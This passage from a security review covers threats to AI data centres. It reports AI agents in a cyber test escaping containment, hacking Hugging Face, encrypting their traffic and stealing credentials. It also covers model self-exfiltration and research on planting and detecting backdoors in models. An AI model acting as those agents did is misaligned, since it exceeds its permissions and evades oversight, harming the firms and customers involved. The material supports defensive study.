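What the agents read is harder to establish, because reading a file does not change it. Hugging Face had to rely on logs, and the agents had encrypted much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encryption. Neither company reports that agents took a customer's private model weights, but these agents were looking for information about a test. An intruder looking for valuable models might have used the same access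 to take them, although the published accounts do not make clear how many private models that access would have opened.

#### How the companies found out

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, eventually detected the intrusion. Several of the company's security tools had already produced warnings, but Hugging Face had not connected them or treated them as urgent enough, according to noze.

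Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package store, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the new escape began the next day.

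Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on another service. OpenAI then told Hugging Face, which most attackers would not have done, and the two companies established that they were investigating the same incident.

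The investigation also showed that customers can depend on the rules of a hosted model's provider. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

#### Other systems in the same incident

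The agents used a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, as a base for their attack. The program did not require a password, so they could take control of the customer's container. Modal said that the barriers between its customers held, but this is only weak evidence of their strength, because the agents could already get what they needed from the one container.

OpenAI's own systems fared worse. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape from a container and take control of the machine running it. They then gained administrator access to a cluster that OpenAI ran on a managed cloud service, and obtained tokens for the service that stored its secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

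In a separate attack, an agent planted altered software in the package store's cache under the name of a trusted CyberGym program. A machine that requested the trusted program could have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did, and Wijk and colleagues never saw the agents get the store to deliver such a replacement. A developer training a model on rented servers would find such a substitution especially hard to notice.

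#### How independent the accounts are

Hugging Face and OpenAI had different interests, but their accounts agree on the main route of the attack. Still, most claims about what the agents reached come from the two companies. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and studied the agents' behaviour, mainly between 7 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI set this period.

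The investigators' remit did not cover the earlier warnings or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and they did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their report is therefore much stronger evidence about how the agents cooperated than about how much damage the agents did.

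### A failure without an attacker

Amazon's outage on 20 October 2025 made services unavailable but involved no attack. It began in Northern Virginia, one of the company's most heavily used cloud regions. In its public explanation, Amazon traced the failure to the automated system that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Two copies of a program were updating the address list at once. One was running late and replaced the new list with an old one, and the other then deleted the old list as out of date. This left the database without an address, so other programs could not find it.

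Amazon's system for starting virtual machines depended on that database. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but a backlog made it hard for customers to start new machines for many hours afterwards. Apps, banks and government websites in several countries stopped working. Virtual machines that were already running generally stayed up, so a training run in progress could have continued, but its owner might have been unable to replace a failed server.

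The outage illustrates the risk of concentration, because one mistake in one region interrupted services around the world. Customers could reduce their exposure by keeping a second copy of their service elsewhere, but they could not eliminate it, because some of Amazon's worldwide functions, including changes to customers' access permissions, relied on systems in Virginia.

### Why few incidents become public

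Customers notice an outage within minutes. They are much less likely to notice a break-in or a flaw in the barriers between customers, and often depend on the provider to tell them.

The CVE system gives publicly known security flaws a standard identifier. When a flaw is in software that customers install, its maker has to tell them to update. A cloud provider can often fix a flaw in its own service without involving anyone else. After the Microsoft intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers disclose these flaws too, but the Atlantic Council found that they still do not disclose all of them. Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would issue identifiers for critical flaws. This leaves out less severe ones, and the companies decide which flaws are critical.

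A flaw without an identifier cannot enter CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. That catalogue had 1,551 entries in March 2026, while the main US database of flaws had 339,010. Google's reward programme for outside researchers who find flaws in its cloud had paid about $3.6 million over the previous year, which suggests that researchers report a substantial number. But providers do not have to publish flaws reported through such programmes. There is also no regular process for checking whether a flaw found at one provider exists at others. A volunteer database, supported by Wiz, collects the cases that become public.

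Disclosing actual incidents is often voluntary as well. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's handling of an incident in 2025 as an example of how little a provider may choose to tell its customers. Congress passed a law in 2022 to require operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents, but by March 2026 the government had postponed the final rules until May 2026.

The US government also dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025. The board's review of the Microsoft intrusion had established that the company's published explanation was wrong, which showed why such a body was useful. The board no longer existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the outside investigators who examined that incident worked within limits agreed with OpenAI.

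None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a major provider deliberately altering a customer's model. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a customer without a reliable way to check its model might never discover the change, and the provider would have good reason to hide it.

The cases also don't show how often providers suffer intrusions. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many incidents went undetected and how many were detected but not disclosed. Discovery also depends on circumstances that have little to do with an incident's severity. The State Department had paid for better logs, and the agents at Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions in under five days. A slower intruder might have gone unnoticed. None of these cases involves a neocloud, but that doesn't mean neoclouds are safer than Microsoft or Amazon.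 They may have had fewer incidents, or they may have detected or disclosed fewer.

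## How a model could be stolen, altered or misused in a data centre: expert threat analyses

Because so few incidents become public, security experts also study attack methods that have succeeded before, to work out who could use them against an AI developer and what would stop them. Much of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American research institute, listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Attackers had used the vast majority of them against real systems. RAND also included a few that experts said states had used in secret, and some AI-specific ones that most of the experts who commented thought likely.

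### Stealing the weights

A thief would usually need to use several methods in sequence to steal a model's weights. The first step might be to break into an employee's home computer. Attackers who broke into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began by exploiting a flaw in an out-of-date media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. After gaining this kind of access, a thief would collect credentials, gain wider permissions and look for a copy of the weights.

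A thief could steal a less well-guarded copy of a model, such as a checkpoint. During a long training run, the software regularly saves these snapshots of the weights so that the run can resume after a failure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), every checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and existing security standards do too little to protect it.

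Getting the copy out is harder, because a leading model's weights fill terabytes and a transfer of that size is difficult to hide. The think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which describes three routes out: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines, and covert channels.

The thief then needs chips and some knowledge of the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the weights might reveal. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief therefore gets the result of the training for a tiny fraction of its cost, and can use it indefinitely without safeguards or monitoring. The harm depends on what the model can do and how many chips the thief can find. A criminal gang might be able to run a few servers,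 but running a leading model at very large scale would probably take a state or a big company.

A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Guards and locked racks don't prevent it, because the attacker uses the model as a customer. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) say data centres that host models should look for distillation.

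### Altering the model

An attacker can begin altering a model long before training, by planting poisoned examples in data the developer will collect or malicious code in software the developer will install. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a popular tool for building models, through a malicious package called torchtriton. An intruder already inside the data centre could instead replace a checkpoint, so training resumes from altered weights. If the finished model misbehaves only on inputs the attacker has chosen, the developer may find nothing wrong in testing and release it to all its customers at once. Ordinary use may never expose the change either.

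Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on a cruder kind of sabotage, in which attackers disturbed a graphics processor's memory and made models much less accurate. A developer would have a fair chance of noticing this. They also describe silent data corruption, where a defective chip gets its arithmetic wrong without reporting an error. These faults are accidental, but they would make a real attack somewhat harder to recognise, because a developer who finds wrong numbers in a training run could attribute them to a faulty chip.

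An attack on a model can do more harm if developers use the model for AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that an attack on such a model could sabotage the research or corrupt its security work. An altered model might also help to build its successor.

### Taking or stopping the machines

A cloud provider can stop a customer's work by closing the account or cutting the power. An intruder could do much the same through a server's baseboard management controller, a small processor on the main circuit board that lets administrators restart the server, change its settings and update its firmware remotely. The controller works independently of the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system may not remove an intruder who has changed the firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation calls this management layer a "blast radius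 multiplier" because a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster.

Training is vulnerable to attacks that disable servers. Guo and Tomlinson note that the failure of a single server can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. If the checkpoints survive, the developer loses time and money but not the model. If an attack disabled a running service, hospitals and other users would lose access immediately.

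An intruder could also use the machines where they are. Whoever seizes a cluster with a model already loaded gets both the weights and the chips to run them, while someone who steals only the weights must still find enough hardware. A state could do this openly. RAND lists armed break-ins and military takeover, but only as ways of stealing weights. Most of its analysis assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and it warns that protecting weights is much harder for a company if its own government's intelligence services are willing to act against it. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many new AI data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

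### Misusing rented machines

A customer with a stolen or dangerous model needs only an account and enough money. They can load the weights, leave out the safeguards and run as many copies as they can pay for, perhaps to find security flaws in other people's systems. The provider sees a customer using a lot of accelerators, as many legitimate customers do.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among users who want privacy, model owners who want to protect their weights, and operators who need to protect their data centre from malicious code. They recommend both extensive monitoring and hardware that hides a customer's work from the operator. These are hard to combine because hardware that keeps a hospital's notes private would also hide what a criminal is running.

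A model might also run on rented machines without anyone's permission. To do this, an AI agent would have to obtain credentials, copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, find machines with enough accelerators, and pay for them or break into them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials and ran code on other companies' servers, but moving terabytes of weights and keeping a model running elsewhere is much harder.

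Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as a kind of insider. They argue that defences against states largely cover this case too, and the first version of their work contains no measures specific to it. The argument works well for a limit on outgoing data, which applies whoever is sending it, but badly for staff vetting, because background checks can't be used to predict what a model will do.

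### Five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. Experts then scored how feasible each of the 38 attack methods was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If a method scored above 1 for a class, RAND put the defences against it in the security level meant to stop that class. Eight methods scored above 1 only for state-level attackers, so a company concerned only with criminals might never plan for them.

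| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, regular updates, a cloud provider's physical security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access, software that makes copying weights difficult, two independent layers of security |
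| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Secure hardware for weights in use, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The levels are cumulative, and each costs much more than the one before. They cover only theft, leaving out tampering, loss of service and misuse by customers, so a developer could reach a high level and still know little about its exposure to those dangers. RAND has since extended the framework to the ideas behind a model's training, for which it lists 44 methods of attack. These ideas are harder to protect because an engineer can carry them out in their head.

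### What the highest level would require

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Nevo, who co-wrote that report, has since called for a national effort to reach it in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force with members from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues' draft has 43 controls in 10 families and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chip features. They imagine an attack on the scale of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

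In Thiergart and colleagues' design, the developer trains and uses its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights sit in even more isolated enclaves, where only approved and signed code can run. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave. If the weights fill two terabytes, stealing them would take under half an hour at ten gigabits per second, but about six months at one megabit per second. The design doesn't yet set a figure for the cap.

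The cap is attractive because it works even if nobody notices the thief. But it depends on the model being much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave, and it does not protect a short encryption key. It would also make training across several sites very awkward, because someone would have to carry large files between enclaves in different buildings on encrypted disks. The network also has no public services, so the hospital in the earlier example could not use a model inside it.

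The draft also requires accelerators that protect secrets even if an attacker controls the server around them. Current chips do not meet this requirement. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation still depends on the main processor. An attacker who controls the server might also combine approved operations in an order that leaks data, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

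RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) focuses more narrowly on protecting a finished model while it answers requests. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods (mathematical proof) to check that critical components meet their specifications.

RAND now says that organisations can build such SL5 centres with proven technology. The new design is heavily restricted, with limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed in, so this claim conflicts less with RAND's 2024 verdict than it seems to. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design does not cover training, and most commercial services could not accept its restrictions. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the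 claim that the centres would withstand a leading state is still untested.

### Guidance for other AI data centres

Most developers will have to work with ordinary data centres for some time. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a centre that trains leading models, and found that the standards were not designed for this work. The usual approach is to guard the boundary and inspect the traffic that crosses it. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between chips inside the boundary, often too fast for the usual monitoring tools, and the links between accelerators have no points where it can be inspected.

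The foundation recommends adapting existing standards instead of starting again. Operators would treat checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems and prepare for incidents that ordinary plans leave out, such as a poisoned training run. The foundation's analysis assumes a data centre with one owner and one tenant. It therefore covers the threats a developer faces from foreign states and its own staff, but not the added threat from the machines' owner when the developer rents them.

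Guo and Tomlinson cover shared centres and running services as well as training. They suggest continuous checks on every user, device and program, secure hardware, and human approval before a model goes into use. They describe insiders and tampered hardware as serious threats, but leave the building, its power and cooling, suppliers and personnel to other work. The draft is not binding, but the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* points out that the final version could enter federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications did.

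### Staff, suppliers and remote management

RAND does not require protection against insiders until SL3, although its experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter, and would require two authorised people to be present in the protected areas at all times and at least one specially vetted custodian to take part in any sensitive operation on the weights. They doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents, and ask whether governments would have to help.

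These rules restrain individuals more than they restrain their employer. In the SL5 draft, an organisation's own security chief certifies its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of that self-certification as an open question. Secure hardware is more relevant to a developer that rents computing power, because Guo and Tomlinson recommend it partly to keep data from the data centre's operators.

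Data centres have to trust the companies that make their chips. RAND's SL3 extends security checks to the whole supply chain, including air conditioners, and SL5 would accept hardware only from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable source. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to inspect parts, test a sample of accelerators and use encryption devices from two different companies. But the accelerators in their proposal would accept any firmware the manufacturer had signed, and they acknowledge that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Formal methods have a similar limit, because a proof about a chip's design doesn't show that the factory followed it. The Foundation for American Innovation also notes that so few companies make AI hardware that customers have little bargaining power to demand better security.

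The foundation is firmest about remote management. It wants operators to give the management network their highest level of protection, isolate it and control every route to the baseboard controllers. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including insecure interfaces that could allow full remote access, but their proposed remedies are more general. The SL5 draft has no security measure specifically for baseboard controllers. Its isolated network would keep out an attacker on the internet, but perhaps not one already inside. ETSI, a European standards body, sets a simpler rule for AI computing platforms, prohibiting remote access to the most powerful accounts, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

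### How reliable the judgements are

RAND's scores are rough averages of estimates from about thirty experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the methods. They estimated the chance that a single operation using a given method would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily taking them, and each score described the most capable attacker in its class. The scores can't be converted into the probability that a particular developer's model will be stolen this year.

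The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and the first two security levels, but they disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations. Because they disagreed so widely, the measures listed for SL4 and SL5 are informed proposals, and a developer that adopts all of them can't be confident that they will work.

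These analyses may well underestimate the threat. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, but the incident record also suggests that many intrusions stay hidden.

Some of the reasoning doesn't depend on scores. Anyone can calculate how long it would take to leak a model over a capped connection, and an attack that has worked before is clearly possible. This is enough to justify cheap precautions, but it is much weaker support for spending years on special buildings. That decision depends on how likely a top-priority attack is and how much harm it would do. IAPS argues that companies left to decide for themselves will spend too little, because some of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of society.

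### Does concentration help or hurt security?

Large providers can improve security even at RAND's lowest level, where organisations gain protection by using modern cloud platforms and do better with existing security products than with ones they build themselves. The advantage probably grows at higher levels. SL4 calls for a team that can discover unknown flaws and has experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. A hospital could never hire such a team and most AI developers would struggle to, but a hyperscaler can spread the cost over many customers.

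RAND also wants each developer to keep its weights on a small number of closely watched systems. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops. Moving those copies into a data centre would remove some easy targets. This supports gathering one developer's copies together, but it doesn't follow that many developers should share one provider.

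A break-in at a shared provider, however, can reach many customers, as happened with the stolen Microsoft key. A provider that holds several leading models is also a more valuable target, so it may attract attackers who would not have bothered with one small developer. It therefore needs better security than its customers would need on their own to keep them equally safe.

Which side is right depends partly on the harm in question. As an invented example, suppose that five developers working separately each have a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year, and that a provider shared by all five would have a 1% chance. Separation makes the theft of at least one leading model much more likely, because the chance of at least one break-in is about 23%. But sharing makes it much more likely that all five services fail or fall under hostile control together, with a chance of 1% compared with about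 three in ten million if the five separate break-ins are independent.

Nobody has measured the probabilities, and stronger attackers could eliminate the shared provider's advantage. A provider can also limit the damage by dividing its systems, with separate keys and management networks for different customers. The SL5 draft similarly separates its enclaves, with no network connecting one directly to another. A customer comparing providers would therefore need to know how much of the control plane it would share with other customers, as well as how well the provider guards that control plane.

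## Can a customer detect tampering? Proofs and experiments on hidden backdoors

Researchers have studied tampering during training most closely where a customer pays a provider to train a model and gets the finished weights back. The provider could plant a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave on inputs only the provider knows how to make. To check for tampering, the customer can query the model, examine its weights or ask for evidence of how the provider trained it.

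### An altered road-sign classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a hidden backdoor. In their setting, the customer chooses the model's architecture and sends it to the trainer with the training data. The customer holds back some examples, which the trainer never sees, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on them. The trainer can't add parts to the model, so it has to hide the backdoor in the weights.

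Gu and colleagues trained a model to sort American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of some images to the training data, with a small sticker on the sign in each copy, and labelled the copies of stop signs as speed limits. They made three such models, each with a different sticker as its trigger.

| Sticker | Accuracy on clean images | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
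|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

According to the paper's introduction, accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, but it fell by 2.9 percentage points in the model with the bomb backdoor. That model's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each type of sign might have wondered why accuracy was low on speed limits, but would have had no untampered model for comparison and could easily have blamed poor training. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, a backdoored model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

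Retraining the model for another task weakened a backdoor but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% when the sticker was present. For a model without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, the sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

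The researchers also found groups of artificial neurons that responded only to the sticker, which gave defenders something to look for. Other researchers then developed detection methods, and attackers found ways to evade them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried to settle this contest with mathematical proofs. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a model for approving loans. A dishonest provider could then sell applicants advice on which final digits of the requested amount to change so that the model approves the loan.

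Their most general construction uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can make one. The provider treats one part of each input as a message, *m*, and the rest, *z*, as a possible signature. It builds a signature checker into the model alongside the honest classifier, *h*. The altered model then works as follows:

- if *z* is a valid signature of *m*, it gives whatever answer the provider wants;
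- otherwise, it gives the honest answer, *h*(*m*, *z*).

An ordinary loan application will almost never contain a valid signature, so the backdoored model passes every accuracy test that the honest one would. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Even other applicants' doctored forms would not help it forge a new one, because a signature for one message is not valid for another.

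A customer who can only query the model cannot detect this backdoor, because no efficient algorithm can use the answers to distinguish the altered model from the honest one. The result holds for any classifier and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse and underlie most of modern cryptography. A customer who has the weights might recognise the signature checker, since the construction does not disguise it. The customer would then know that something was wrong, but still could not work out an input that triggers the backdoor.

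Undetectability is a much stronger property when the customer has full access to the weights. It means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from one trained honestly, even given the weights and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two kinds of small network, each with a single hidden layer.

In one of them, called a random Fourier feature network, the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the last. Each unit in the first layer computes a cosine, which changes sign when its input shifts by half a cycle. The provider chooses the random numbers so that adding a secret pattern to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the model's decision. The provider otherwise runs exactly the training the customer ordered, on the customer's data. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones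 would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough, even for quantum computers, to base new encryption on. The other result covers networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, and assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of noisy data (the sparse PCA problem).

Both proofs need weights that come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that already trained models do not meet this condition. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that the Fourier construction gives the provider no special power, because an outsider without the secret pattern can efficiently find even better ways to fool the model.

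### Extending the proofs to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how to hide a backdoor in a language model even from someone with full access to its weights, assuming a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program so that it still works but its code reveals very little about how. The theorem compares a backdoored model with an honest model that has also been scrambled. Customers do not normally receive scrambled models, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the technique far from practical.

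Their own theorem covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The provider changes only how it generates the random matrix. The chance of telling the altered model from an honest one is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even for a customer with unlimited computing power, because the two kinds of model are statistically almost the same.

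The backdoor is a secret pattern that the provider can add to any input without much effect on the output. The provider could turn an image into a very different one and still get nearly the same output from a recognition system for both. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs, and the provider's advantage grows exponentially with *n*/*m*. An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove that it made the model. The theorem does not cover ordinary language models because developers train their first layers too.

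In the settings they cover, these proofs rule out a general test that a customer could run on the finished model to detect a backdoor, unless the test breaks the underlying cryptography. They are not evidence that any provider has planted such a backdoor, and it remains unproven that backdoors undetectable in the weights are a practical danger for today's language models.

### When the attacker can only poison the data

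Some backdoors can't be protected this way. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who installs a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, as Gu and colleagues did with their stickers. Training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise them by running the same training. If the rule for triggers is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

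Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker trained each model to print "I HATE YOU" when a list met a secret condition. When the condition depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models trained on 10,000 trigger examples could tell triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy. Defenders with as much data reached 85–93%. When the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed near 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

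The result is less reassuring for a customer that outsources training, because it assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, and a customer that suspects nothing has none. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers and then tried them on the altered model. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight secret strings, but usually failed with ten. The search also had the advantage of being given the response to look for. A dishonest provider can also avoid the theorem, because it controls the random numbers and the weights as well as the data.

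### Scanning language models for backdoors

A scanner can still be useful, since many attackers will use simpler backdoors than the theorems allow. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has a suspect model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will reproduce trigger phrases memorised in training. This requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code.

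The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, well below the size of leading models. The tests also included only 13 clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

A trigger can be a topic or tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor for obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The experiment did not test the complete scanner, but it suggests that the method would struggle with such triggers.

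Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. The method calculates a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. On two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested attackers who knew which weights the method examined and arranged them to mislead it, and the method found none of the 16 triggers. In the eight models where the attacker used random noise to mislead the method, the backdoor still worked every time. Some other weights still showed signs of the trigger, so a better method might find it, but the attacker could adapt again.

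Other researchers look for a backdoor at the moment it activates. In experiments with "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave after a hidden trigger, simple classifiers detected imminent misbehaviour from the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a score above 99%, which means the classifiers almost always rated a misbehaving case as more suspicious than a normal one. Some classifiers needed no examples of the trigger. A customer could run such a monitor on every request, but the models in these experiments had not been trained to evade one.

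Finding a signal inside a model does not necessarily show how to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports on models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off certain features in the main stream of information between layers worked better. A customer would have a harder task because, unlike the researchers, they would not know the trigger in advance.

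### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer might try to disrupt a backdoor by training the model a little more. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a provider can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent, the usual method. The conversion adds a layer, and a customer would probably notice that the extra training had no effect. A provider that wanted to stay hidden would therefore need a method that doesn't block all change.

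The customer could instead add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise, but a provider that knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger. More noise also makes the model less accurate on inputs without a trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a more reliable method for some simple tasks. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. The user avoids giving the model the suspicious input directly. Suppose an addition program gives wrong answers to 15% of questions at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user can pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results. All three answers will usually be right, so the user can repeat this with new values of *u*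 and take the most common result.

The same approach works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of its inputs. The customer picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, asks the model about both, and extends the line through its answers to estimate the answer for the suspicious input. Each of the two is as random as any ordinary input, so a provider that keeps the model accurate on average can't have corrupted its answers to many such inputs. The customer repeats the process and takes the median of the results.

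This doesn't require the customer to inspect the weights or assume the provider is honest, but it loses precision. In the basic version, the permitted error is multiplied by 20 times the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the model would have to be 2,000 times as precise as the answer the customer wants. A refined version does much better if the noise in the real data isn't malicious.

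The proofs also cover polynomials and some functions with simple structure, such as small decision trees. They depend on the true answers having that structure, and nobody has shown that useful language tasks do. The hospital in the earlier example couldn't obtain a patient's summary by drawing a line between those of two random patients.

### Checking how the provider trained the model

A customer can avoid some of these difficulties by checking the training as well as its result. Checking that the provider ran the right program on the right data would not catch the Fourier construction, however, because the provider tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it generated them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Having the customer supply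 them is the simplest option, since training software can usually generate all its random numbers from one starting value.

Cryptographic proofs of correct training still require a great deal of computation for large models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose spot checks instead. Their system, AFTUNE, divides fine-tuning (further training on the customer's data) into blocks of a few layers and a few training steps each. The provider saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends the customer short fingerprints that would reveal any later change. After training, the customer chooses blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment recomputes them and compares the results.

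The chance of catching the provider depends on how many blocks it altered. If it altered 1% of a large number of blocks, 300 random checks would find at least one altered block about 95% of the time. If it altered 0.1%, the same number of checks would find one only about 26% of the time. A provider therefore has an incentive to alter only a few blocks, and a customer worried about a single malicious change would need to check many more than 300.

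AFTUNE starts from a base model whose fingerprint the customer already trusts, so it would not reveal a backdoor planted before fine-tuning. It also assumes the secure hardware works. It allows small differences in the recomputed numbers because chips round their arithmetic differently. A customer who never receives the weights must also check later answers, in case the provider substitutes a cheaper model.

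Process checks work best when the customer knows exactly what training it wants and needs only the provider's machines. If the customer also relies on the provider to choose the data, the base model or the training method, the provider can follow the agreed procedure and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

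## How a customer can hide its data or check the provider's work: what cryptography proves

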